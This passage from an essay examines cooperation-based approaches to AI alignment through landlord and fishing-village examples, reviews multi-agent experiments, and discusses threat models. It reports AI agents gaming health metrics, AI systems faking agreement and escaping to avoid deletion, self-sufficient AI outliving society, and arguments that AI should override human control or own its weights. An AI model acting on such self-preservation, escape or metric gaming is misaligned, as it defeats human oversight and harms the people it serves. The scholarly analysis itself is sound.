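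Under the third thesis, the assistant might first tell the landlord that the fund has twice covered rent he would otherwise have lost, but it should draft the notice if he still wants it. Under the fourth, the assistant may instead have to try to keep the room as it is. If the arrangement saves each household $100 a month, for example, the tenants would lose $1,200 so that the landlord could gain $400.

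Harsanyi's theorem is the main theoretical argument for the fourth thesis. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that we can compare everyone's preferences as the theorem requires, or that any computer could work out how to satisfy them all. They also think that nobody in a position to build an impartially benevolent AI has an incentive to do so. A landlord, for example, wouldn't pay for an assistant that took the tenants' side. Adding up people's judgments can also go wrong. If most of the people who rate a chatbot's answers don't recognise antisemitic tropes, training on their ratings won't remove those tropes.

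Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these raters are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not reporting what they personally want. The researchers therefore propose aligning each AI system with the standards of its social role, and letting everyone affected negotiate those standards. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, leaves hard choices to that person, doesn't manipulate anyone, and may refuse to harm others directly.

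Standards like these are relational norms, because what one party owes another depends on their relationship. For example, a secretary may write her employer's letters, but a tutor shouldn't write his pupil's essays. A good secretary would probably type the landlord's notice, perhaps after asking whether he had thought of charging the tenants. But it isn't obvious whether a lawful notice counts as directly harming the tenants, and her role doesn't settle that.

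### Serving a larger whole

Other proposals would have the agent attend to the system it belongs to. The entrepreneur Emmett Shear and his company Softmax call their version organic alignment, in which each agent's job is to find its role in the group. According to Softmax's *Align to flourish*, agents that depend on one another can come to share the goal of their group's healthy development and flourishing. Like Bar-Yam, Softmax compares these agents to the cells of a body, which it says share the goal of keeping the organism flourishing.

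Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. That works until the person or the rules are wrong, and the smarter the AI system is, the more often its own judgment will be better. Softmax wants to start with small groups of agents that learn their roles from one another in simple simulated worlds. Each successful group would then act as a single, larger agent and learn to form groups with others like it, until these agents could form groups with humans too.

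Softmax doesn't explain how such an agent would settle a dispute between people. Unlike a liver cell, the assistant has to work out which system it belongs to. If it belongs to the building, breaking up the tenants' arrangement seems to damage a healthy part of that system. If it belongs to the landlord's business, the tenants are customers and drafting notices is part of its role.

The parts of a system need not share its goal. *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026), a preprint, gives the example of an electrical grid, whose frequency rises when generators supply more power than people use and falls when they supply less. Each generator responds to the frequency, and together they restore the balance without information about total demand, much as buyers and sellers in a market respond to prices. The preprint calls the network of relationships that produces this result a virtual governor,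 and argues that decentralised systems always align their parts to one.

This account helps explain how coordination works, but the landlord is already responding to a price. He can see from the shop's offer that someone values the room at $400 a month, but he has no similar measure of what the childcare is worth, because nobody pays for it. An assistant that followed market prices would draft the notice. The preprint also compares the virtual governor to the dictator in Arrow's theorem, since a coordinated system behaves as if it had a single ranking of outcomes. But Arrow's dictator is a member of the society, so the theorem doesn't show that a coordinated system must have a governor that isn't one of its parts.

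Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, starts from relationships, as Metz does. Under Tang's proposal, called civic care, an AI system would resemble a team coach or facilitator. Its duty would be to the relationship between people, not to one person's preferences or the sum of everyone's. Each system would be a steward for a single community and have no goals beyond it.

A steward for the building would presumably ask the landlord and the tenants what they need and help them look for terms they could accept before drafting anything. This is attractive, but it makes the assistant a mediator when the landlord asked for a secretary. And if the talks fail, the steward can't use a duty to the relationship to decide whether to write the notice, because either choice damages the relationship.

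### Living together without agreeing

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) suggest that AI systems should aim to behave appropriately. They define appropriate behaviour as whatever a community's conventions and norms call for in a given setting, and say that people maintain those norms by showing approval and disapproval. For example, an AI assistant may swear when helping to write comedy but not when helping a kindergarten teacher.

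Some proponents of cooperation-based values think earlier alignment work focused on the wrong problem. In 2016, researchers used the example of a cleaning robot that has to throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a lost phone, and the difference seemed very hard to specify. Today's language models can already make this distinction, so developers can just tell one to act as a human janitor would. When a model fails, it has usually lost track of its role.

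Their larger disagreement is about what holds a society together. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome* *quilt*, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This is the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would end up agreeing on a single ethics. They borrow the image of the quilt from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Societies are patchworks of communities with lasting disagreements, and courts, legislatures and habits of compromise are the stitches. So they replace the question of how to align AI with human values by an older one, "How can we live together?" They propose four principles for design:

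- AI systems should have rich information about the setting in which they are working.
- Communities should be able to adapt the systems they use to their own norms, within limits set by the wider society.
- The systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- Many overlapping authorities, from users to regulators, should share control over what counts as appropriate.

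Leibo and colleagues' 2024 proposal is the closest of these to the functional account. They say that what matters is "the health of the conflict resolution mechanisms", because a society's stability and flourishing depend on them. They also want the losers of any decision to stay engaged with society. But their advice is about design, and they don't claim that healthy institutions make moral claims true.

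An assistant of this kind would consider the landlord's city, its housing law, and how people there expect landlords to behave. If such notices are common, it would draft one, and might include how the tenants can challenge it and where they can get advice. Because a lawful notice followed by a fair hearing is a working conflict-resolution mechanism, this assistant would protect the housing court, while Tang's steward would try to save the arrangement itself.

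Leibo and colleagues admit that appropriate behaviour can be wrong, and give the example of slavery, which people once considered appropriate. They also cite research showing that women do most of the thankless tasks at work, and that they volunteer for them, get asked to do them, and agree to do them more often than men. If two women do nearly all the childcare in a building and everyone, including them, thinks this is normal, an agent that protects the childcare arrangement because it works would also protect the unequal division of work.

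The caste society is a harder case. Centuries without revolt make its conflict-resolution mechanisms look very healthy. The quilt paper lists upholding established hierarchies among different cultures' ideas of fairness, alongside equal shares and reward for effort. A community that held this idea could customise its assistants to match. The wider society is supposed to set limits, but in the caste society it agrees with the landowners.

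### Alignment as a balance problem

In *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, Mossakowski and Grass (2026) consider a later stage, when an AI system might have its own aims and moral status. They expect attempts to control such a system to fail and perhaps provoke a rebellion. They would rather raise it as good parents raise a child, with firm guidance at first and more freedom as it shows that it can cooperate. They call alignment "a balance problem" and say that safety comes from designing stable equilibria in which humans and AI systems both have reasons to keep cooperating.

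They prefer the Berge equilibrium to the ordinary equilibria of self-interested players. In a Berge equilibrium, given what each player does, the others are doing whatever is best for that player. Mutual cooperation is a Berge equilibrium in the dollar version of the prisoner's dilemma. If Ann cooperates, Ben does best for her by cooperating too, since she then gets $3 instead of $0. Mutual defection isn't one, because either player could raise the other's payoff from $1 to $5 by cooperating.

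This gets the right answer by assuming that Ann and Ben are trying to help each other, but someone has to make that assumption true. Mossakowski and Grass say that the players must understand each other's goals, believe that the other is trying to help, and be able to detect and punish betrayal. They concede that current AI development meets none of these conditions.

These proposals also use correlated equilibria, in which players coordinate by following a shared signal. Two drivers at a crossroads can follow a traffic light, and neither gains by ignoring it if the other obeys. A publicly negotiated constitution might provide such a signal for humans and AI systems. But a traffic light works only while both drivers could be hurt in a crash. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that the value of human cooperation to an AI falls to zero once the AI no longer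 depends on humans, however many AIs there are.

Mossakowski and Grass write about relations between humans and AI systems, so they don't say how an assistant should treat a landlord and his tenants. If we extend their idea, the assistant should look for an outcome that both sides have reason to keep. Letting the tenants rent the room would qualify, but so might clearing it, if the tenants then lost touch with one another and couldn't object. Mossakowski and Grass want the parties to have moral reasons to cooperate as well as selfish ones, which could rule out clearing the room. But it would then be ruled out by the moral reasons, which balance alone doesn't supply.

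### What the landlord and tenants would agree to

A contract design asks what the people affected would accept. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system should approximate the agreement that rational parties would reach, and put only as much effort into it as the case deserves. Their formal version takes the ideal agreement to be the one with the highest Nash product. The agent then chooses a method m, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, to maximise

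E[Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δuₙ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ)].

Here xₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Δuᵢ is what person i gains from it compared with no agreement, and C is the cost of using the method. E is the expected value, used because the agent is unsure what people want.

For the landlord, the cheapest method is a rule such as "owners may stop lending out their property", which tells the assistant to draft the notice. If it simulates a negotiation instead, it may find something better. Let dollars stand for utility, and suppose that without a deal the landlord gets $400 from the shop and the tenants get nothing. If the twelve households together pay him p dollars a month to keep the room, he gains p − 400 and each household gains 100 − p/12. The Nash product for all thirteen parties is

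(p − 400) × (100 − p/12)¹².

It is highest when the rent p is about $462, which leaves the landlord and every household about $62 better off. So the assistant should suggest that he offer the tenants the room at that rent.

But this answer depends on who counts as a party. If the tenants bargain as a single group, the product is (p − 400) × (1,200 − p), which is largest at a rent of $800. They pay much more because they are now one of two parties instead of twelve of thirteen. As in Ann and Ben's bargain, the answer also depends on what happens without a deal. If the tenants are entitled to go on using the room for nothing, the landlord would have to pay them at least $1,200 a month to leave. The room is worth only $400 to him, so the tenants would stay and pay no rent. The assistant can't use the formula to decide which starting point is fair.

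Levine and colleagues tested how well language models can use these methods. They wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file belonging to a colleague who can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule gives the right answer. In the 120 hard ones, everyone does better if the agent breaks the rule. Models told to follow rules used little computation but often got the hard cases wrong. Those told to simulate a bargain were almost always right but used the most computation. Those told to choose a method first came in between.

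The researchers decided which answers counted as correct, using the outcome of an ideal bargain for the hard cases. So the experiment shows that models can work out what people would agree to in fairly simple cases, and can save effort by doing so selectively, but it doesn't show that such agreements are right.

Levine and colleagues think users should be able to steer their own agents within limits. An agent should not severely or permanently harm other people, or prevent other people's agents from achieving their goals. Taken literally, the second limit would rule out much ordinary competition, such as outbidding someone for a flat. The first probably allows the notice, unless a tenant would lose her job without the childcare. So if the landlord rejects the assistant's suggestion, the assistant may draft the notice under both the contract design and the simplest preference design, though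 under the contract design it would try harder to avoid doing so.

### Changing the institutions too

Even a well-designed assistant may serve an organisation with bad aims. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that we need to align institutions and AI systems with people's values at the same time. They describe how a wish for meaningful connection turns into "daily active users" for a social media platform and then into quarterly revenue for investors. If our landlord were a company that judged its managers by income per square metre, its accounts would show the room only as wasted space, and a better assistant wouldn't change that.

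Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record why people care about something and how one value supports another. A preference ranking can show that the tenants want the room more than a discount on the rent. A thick model could also record that they want it because it lets them rely on one another, so a bigger cupboard elsewhere wouldn't replace it. Such a model limits what can count as a value, much as grammar limits what can count as a sentence, but leaves people free to decide which values to hold. They admit that the work is still mostly theoretical. The assistant would still have to weigh the tenants' reliance on one another against the landlord's income.

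*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) relies more on rules and oversight than on the agent's own values. It recommends boundaries, feedback and constant monitoring, in the hope of producing an imperfect but correctable system. For our building, that could mean a law giving tenants longer notice, which would bind every landlord's assistant. A shared rule has a practical advantage because, without one, landlords may switch from assistants that try to mediate to ones that just write the notice. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) takes up a similar problem by examining whether alignment can last in an evolving population of AI agents, not only whether one agent can have it.

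### The documents developers write

AI companies already write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude, and OpenAI has the Model Spec. In constitutional AI, as Levine and colleagues describe it, a model criticises and revises its own answers using such a document, and its developers then train it on the results. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see this as a step away from preferences, because it makes explicit that the target is a set of principles for good assistance.

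Edelman and colleagues criticize both constitutional AI and the Model Spec as "values-as-text", meaning that they state values in ordinary language without explaining what a value is or how values fit together. They warn that models can then misapply vague principles. For example, an AI moderator might ban members of a minority for reclaiming a slur that others use against them. Developers also have to keep patching the text as new cases come up.

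Mossakowski and Grass object to humans writing documents such as Claude's constitution for AI systems, and would like the two to negotiate them together, in careful steps. They note that Claude's constitution allows the model some independence and speaks of its personality and identity, but they think it still leaves ultimate goals and final decisions to humans.

The landlord's request shows why it matters how a document like this ranks the user's wishes, what a wide range of people could accept, and the protection of social structures. If the user's wishes come first, the assistant drafts the notice. If broad acceptability comes first, it probably suggests a rent before drafting the notice. If social structures come first, the assistant has to know which ones the principle covers, because the housing court and the landlord's property rights are social structures as much as the tenants' fund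 is.

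## Whether the account can specify an artificial agent's values

Engineers who want an AI agent to protect a social system have to decide more than which structures count. They also have to decide:

- who belongs to the system;
- which of its states count as healthy;
- how long it has to stay healthy;
- how to weigh a gain for some members against a loss for others.

The simplest specification is a rule for choosing plans:

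Choose the plan that maximises P(sₜ ∈ A for every t ≤ T).

Here sₜ is the state of the system at time t, A is the set of acceptable states, and T is the end of the period. Under the formula, the agent should maximise the probability that the system stays in A until T. The formula has no term for happiness, rights or anyone's preferences, so it can look like a way to avoid arguing about morality.

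Suppose an AI agent manages a lake for a village of five families. Each family needs 7 tons of fish a month, or 35 tons in all, but after a long drought they can catch only 28 tons a month without shrinking the stock. The agent has three plans. If the families share the shortage, everyone goes hungry, and there is a 30% chance that people will fish secretly at night and ruin the lake within ten years. If the village expels one family, the other four have enough, and the chance of ruin falls to 5%. If the village borrows money to buy the missing food, nobody goes hungry at first, but there is a 60% chance that the loans will run out within ten years and the families will overfish.

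The table gives the probability that the village stays in an acceptable state for ten years, for four choices of A.

| Acceptable states | Share the shortage | Expel a family | Borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lake has fish | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| The lake has fish, and everyone in the village has enough to eat | 0% | 95% | 40% |
| The lake has fish, and all five families live in the village | 70% | 0% | 40% |
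| The lake has fish, and all five families live in the village and have enough to eat | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The agent expels a family under the first two definitions, shares the shortage under the third and borrows under the fourth. It calculates equally well each time. Whoever chose A had already answered the moral question of whether a village may expel a family to save itself.

The period matters too. If T is one year and the loans are certain to last that long, the agent can borrow with no risk of failure under any of the four definitions, even if ruin follows in the second year. Membership also matters. Under the second definition, the expelled family's hunger does not count because the family no longer lives in the village.

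The rule also makes no trade-offs. It treats all states in A as equally good and all states outside it as equally bad, so one family going slightly short for a month counts the same as everyone starving. An agent following the rule would lock up the boats every night if that raised the probability of success from 95% to 95.1%. An engineer could fix this by giving each state a score, but would then have to decide how bad one family's exile is compared with another family's hunger, which is the kind of comparison utilitarians also have to make.

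Copp's theory favours the fourth definition if a society has to meet every member's needs, but the second may be enough if the society only has to meet most members' needs. It also isn't obvious that the agent should borrow, since borrowing will probably ruin everyone. The engineers could sensibly ask the families which risks they would accept, but the agent's values would then depend on what the families want, as they do on the preference view.

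### Is morality a fixed target?

Even if everyone agreed today on which states are acceptable, the agreement might not suit later conditions. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) argues that morality isn't a fixed set of values that developers can train a model to follow. It compares morality to a computer's operating system, which helps a society hold together under particular conditions, and argues that no such system is best for all conditions. Some societies facing chronic scarcity abandoned or killed their elderly members and considered this virtuous. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people who had regarded privacy as almost inviolable came to think it irresponsible to refuse to share data about their health and movements. A developer who trains a model on one society's morality at one time would therefore treat temporary norms as universal.

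The pandemic is a weak example, because people can apply the same principle differently when the facts change. Someone who thinks we may keep our movements private unless secrecy endangers others will judge differently once an infection is spreading, and a model could learn that principle too.

The killing of the elderly is a better example, but it raises a problem for Sornette and colleagues. They describe the practice as adaptive, and they list caste systems among the customs that societies have justified. A model that adopted whatever morality held its society together would have helped with both. If developers want a model to change its values as conditions change, they need a way to tell improvement from decline.

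Sornette and colleagues accept one fixed imperative, to limit suffering and keep society viable. But these aims conflict in the sacrifice society, so developers would still have to choose between them.

### Experiments with societies of AI agents

Perhaps agents could work out good norms for themselves by living together. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests this in a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a language model share a resource, such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

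The researchers tested fifteen models. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for twelve months in 53.3% of runs, and most models never did. When they added a greedy newcomer to a group of four after three months, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%.

Groups lasted longer when the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. The prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also told agents how much they could take before the resource would shrink. It may have helped mainly by sparing them this calculation, rather than by teaching them a moral lesson. Piatti and colleagues think most models failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of their catches.

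*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that models that reason better did not cooperate better. In each of fifteen rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. The pool grew by 60% and the agents in it shared it equally. If all seven were in the same pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, although the group gained. Agents could also join an institution whose members paid to reward or punish one another.

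Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary language model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 people gave in the experiment this one copied. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4. The other reasoning models averaged between 9.2 and 12.6, and the other ordinary models between 13.7 and 14.9. These models are now old, but *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), drawing on this and later research, reports that stronger reasoning doesn't reliably produce cooperation. It may even make the selfish choice easier to find.

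Some newer models cooperate readily, though not always for a good reason. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, ran 3,950 games with five recent models. In each game, six players start with 40 units each and have ten rounds to put a total of 120 units into a shared pool. If they fail, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. If they split the cost equally, each player pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. So paying is better for the group only if p is above one half.

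Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed at zero risk, where a group that contributes its full share gives up half its savings for nothing. Several models could identify which strategy paid more at a given risk, but this hardly affected their contributions. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced most models' contributions at zero risk.

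An agent that contributes whether or not anything threatens the group is cooperating out of habit rather than responding to what the group needs. Such a habit isn't necessarily bad, and people often keep promises out of habit, but an experimenter who saw only the high-risk games could easily mistake it for good judgement.

Conventions among AI agents can be misleading in a similar way. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026), 24 agents met in random pairs and each proposed a name from a list of ten. The agents came to agree on one name, but apparently because copies of the same model favoured the same name from the start, not because they had negotiated. When each agent saw the list in a different order, seven of eight models still reached agreement but took one and a half to two and a half times as long, and the eighth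 no longer reached agreement reliably. In another game, swapping the order of the two actions lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points. After 9,115 runs with twelve models, Bin Tareaf concluded that such societies support only exploratory claims.

The numbers for the village lake come from the harshest version of an experiment in Rehm's *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). Five agents share a fishery for up to twelve rounds and can write laws as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, move resources between agents or exile a member, and it takes effect if a majority votes for it.

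When fish were plentiful, nobody starved in 52.5% of communities without laws and 75% of those with them, although this difference wasn't statistically significant after Rehm corrected for the number of comparisons. When the lake could feed only four, the figures were 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Across all versions of the game, 16.9% of proposed laws had a preview that named the member they would exile, but only 1.6% of these passed.

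In the harshest version, letting the agents reason for longer raised success to 27.5%, or 11 of 40 communities. Giving them a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortage of 7 units in every round, raised it to the same level. All eleven successful communities with longer reasoning had removed members, while ten of the eleven with a treasury kept all five. The scores are the same because Rehm counts a community as intact if nobody starves, whether or not it has exiled anyone. This matches the second definition in the village table. Rehm says so and tracks exile separately, but developers who trained agents on the headline score alone would give them no reason to prefer sharing the treasury to expelling a neighbour.

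Developers also can't simply adopt whatever the agents vote for. When Rehm put the same exile law to the agents again, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the victim and 55% of the time if the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Votes that depend so heavily on how the choice is presented are a poor basis for deciding who may stay in a community.

These experiments mainly measure how agents treat members of their own group. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in an attack on an outside company, which shows that cooperation among agents doesn't protect outsiders.

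### Can agents game a measure of health?

An agent that tries to improve a measure may not improve what people wanted to measure. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law. If the villagers judge their village's health by the number of hungry residents, the agent can improve the figure by expelling the hungry. If a city asks an agent to reduce hostile political messages, the agent may succeed by discouraging people from discussing politics at all. A more capable agent will find more of these shortcuts, including some that nobody thought to prohibit. Every figure might look excellent while people lost control over their lives in ways nobody measured.

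A defender of Tang's civic care can reply that agents should be kept local. Members of a small community can publish its measures, check them against what they see around them and change them when they go wrong. They don't need a complete moral theory to notice, for example, that two neighbours have stopped speaking. They can also practise on today's recommendation systems, which already optimize for measures such as time spent on a site, before they trust anything more capable.

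This seems right for harms that people can see. But suppose every village around the lake has its own agent, and each agent improves its village's figures by sending a hungry family to the next village. Every village reports progress while the same family keeps moving and stays hungry. Defenders of local government usually recommend a joint council for such cases, but the council would need its own measure of how the whole region is doing, and the agents could game that measure too.

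A persuasive agent might also change what people notice or complain about. Local oversight then helps only as long as people can recognise when an agent is misleading them. It could still be worth having, because it might delay the problem long enough for people to find a better approach or decide not to build more capable agents.

### Agents that need nobody

Many arguments for cooperation appeal to mutual need. Rowers need each other, and so did our foraging ancestors. But an AI system that controlled its own power stations, chip factories and robots might not need people. If it were also far more powerful than everything else, it might not need any other agent's cooperation.

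Competition among many AI systems could lead to a similar result. Suppose two systems start out the same size. One grows by 10% a year, and the other grows by 8% because it spends some of its income on looking after people. After a hundred years, the first is more than six times as large. A law could require both to support a certain number of people, but each would gain by spending as little as it could on that support.

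Huynh and colleagues' results suggest that competition doesn't always favour the selfish. Within a single group of six, the agent that contributes least keeps the most, so a process that copies successful agents favours it. In a larger population that forms new groups at random, the same process favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high. Agents that contribute too little do better than their companions but can make their groups fail. The possibility of failure discourages selfishness only if the selfish agent suffers when its group fails, and a self-sufficient AI system wouldn't.

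One reply is that no AI system is likely to become that independent. Several companies are building systems of similar ability, each system runs as many copies that would have to coordinate, and people still operate most of the physical machinery. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) adds that AI systems would have reason to stop any one of them from taking over, and that a war with humanity would endanger the supply chains and power grids they depend on.

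These are good reasons to expect cooperation for some time. They give less assurance that it will be permanent, because people could become less useful as robots improve. Alliances among AI systems might also protect only AI systems. And an AI system could harm people without a war, by gradually taking over the land and energy they need.

People might instead become part of a larger whole that includes AI, much as some bacteria became part of other cells billions of years ago. Those bacteria survive as mitochondria, which supply the cells with energy. If survival is the only test, that counts as success. But most people would also want some say in how they live, which mitochondria don't have.

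Softmax's comparison between agents and the cells of a body suggests a more direct danger. In cancer, cells stop responding to the body's signals and multiply at its expense. Unlike a tumour, which dies with its host, a self-sufficient AI system could outlive the society it destroyed. Bodies destroy many abnormal cells before they spread, so if we take the comparison seriously, a society of agents needs some way to stop a dangerous member while it is still weak. That would be a form of control, which organic alignment was supposed to make less necessary.

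A functionalist can still say that an AI system that needs nobody acts wrongly if it destroys a society. But, as with Ann's broken promise, the wrongness of the act gives the system no selfish reason to refrain. It would have to care about people whether or not it needed them.

### The Psychopathy Pill

Suppose developers manage to create an AI system that cares about people. It might acquire something like a human moral sense from human writing and its training. If it could also rewrite itself, it might find that this moral sense interfered with its other goals and delete it.

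Sekatskaya answers with a thought experiment about a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop you from caring about babies and might even make you enjoy killing them. Someone offers you a reward for taking it, and nobody would punish you. You would refuse, because you care about babies now and know what the pill might lead you to do. She thinks an AI system could refuse to delete its moral sense for the same reason.

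Her two main conditions are that the AI system must be a free agent that identifies with its values, and that people must recognise it as an agent with rights. If its developers force values on it by threatening to change or delete it, she expects it to fake agreement and look for a way to escape. She would therefore make deletion a crime and give AI systems ownership of their own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and of the computers they run on.

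The thought experiment does show that being able to change its values needn't give an agent a reason to do so, because it has to judge any change by the values it has at the time. But the argument doesn't help if an AI system never had the right values, and it is hard to tell whether a system has them. In Rehm's experiment, a single sentence of framing could raise the rate at which agents voted for their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. Votes in a simulation may not reveal a model's deepest commitments, if it has any, but these agents don't seem to identify firmly with their values.

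Values can also disappear without anyone facing a choice about whether to give them up. An AI system may help build its successor, which helps build the next. If each version kept 99% of the previous version's concern for people, only about 37% would remain after a hundred versions.

Sekatskaya's second defence is that a contract between humans and AI systems could hold even if the AI systems had only selfish reasons to keep it. Such a contract again depends on mutual need. The rights she proposes would give an AI system less reason to attack people who might otherwise delete it, but one of them, the right to own the computers it runs on, would also bring it closer to not needing people.

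The pill raises a further problem for the functional account. You refuse it for the babies' sake, not because your society needs adults who care about babies. Suppose an AI valued people only as parts of a working system. If it found that the system would run just as well without them, it would have no reason to refuse a pill that made it indifferent to them. It would be more likely to refuse if it cared about the people themselves.

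### More modest uses

Engineers could still use facts about what keeps a society working without making its health an agent's ultimate goal. For example, they could make avoiding collapse a constraint, so that the agent does what people ask as long as the risk of disaster stays below some limit. People who disagree about what a good village is like may still agree that it shouldn't destroy its lake. Similarly, Sornette and colleagues think humanity's survival works better as a negative constraint than as a positive objective, because it doesn't determine how we should settle our other conflicts.

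Constraints also have to be chosen carefully. If the village allows at most a 10% chance of ruining the lake within ten years, the only plan that qualifies is to expel a family. If it also prohibits expulsion, no plan qualifies. But the agent can then report this and let the families decide which limit to relax, whereas an agent that has to maximise a score will carry out whichever plan scores highest.

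Local norms can also guide an agent. An agent that starts work in a fishing village should find out who fishes where before it suggests improvements, because people have made plans that depend on the existing arrangement. In the mixed groups that Huynh and colleagues tested, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round often caused the group to fail when the other players contributed exactly their fair share. But a norm may be as unfair as the convention that gives greens 6 and yellows 4, or as arbitrary as the names in Bin Tareaf's game. The existence of a norm gives the agent a reason to ask before breaking it, but no reason to defend it against people who want to change it.

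Finally, social health can serve as a check on an agent that follows preferences. For example, the landlord's assistant tells him about the rent fund before it drafts the notice, and he may then change his mind.

That kind of check helps the happy society less, because its members already know they are ruining their soil. An assistant that only warned them would still help them do it. To do more, the assistant would need permission to refuse some requests, and the best reason to give it that permission is that the members' descendants will go hungry.
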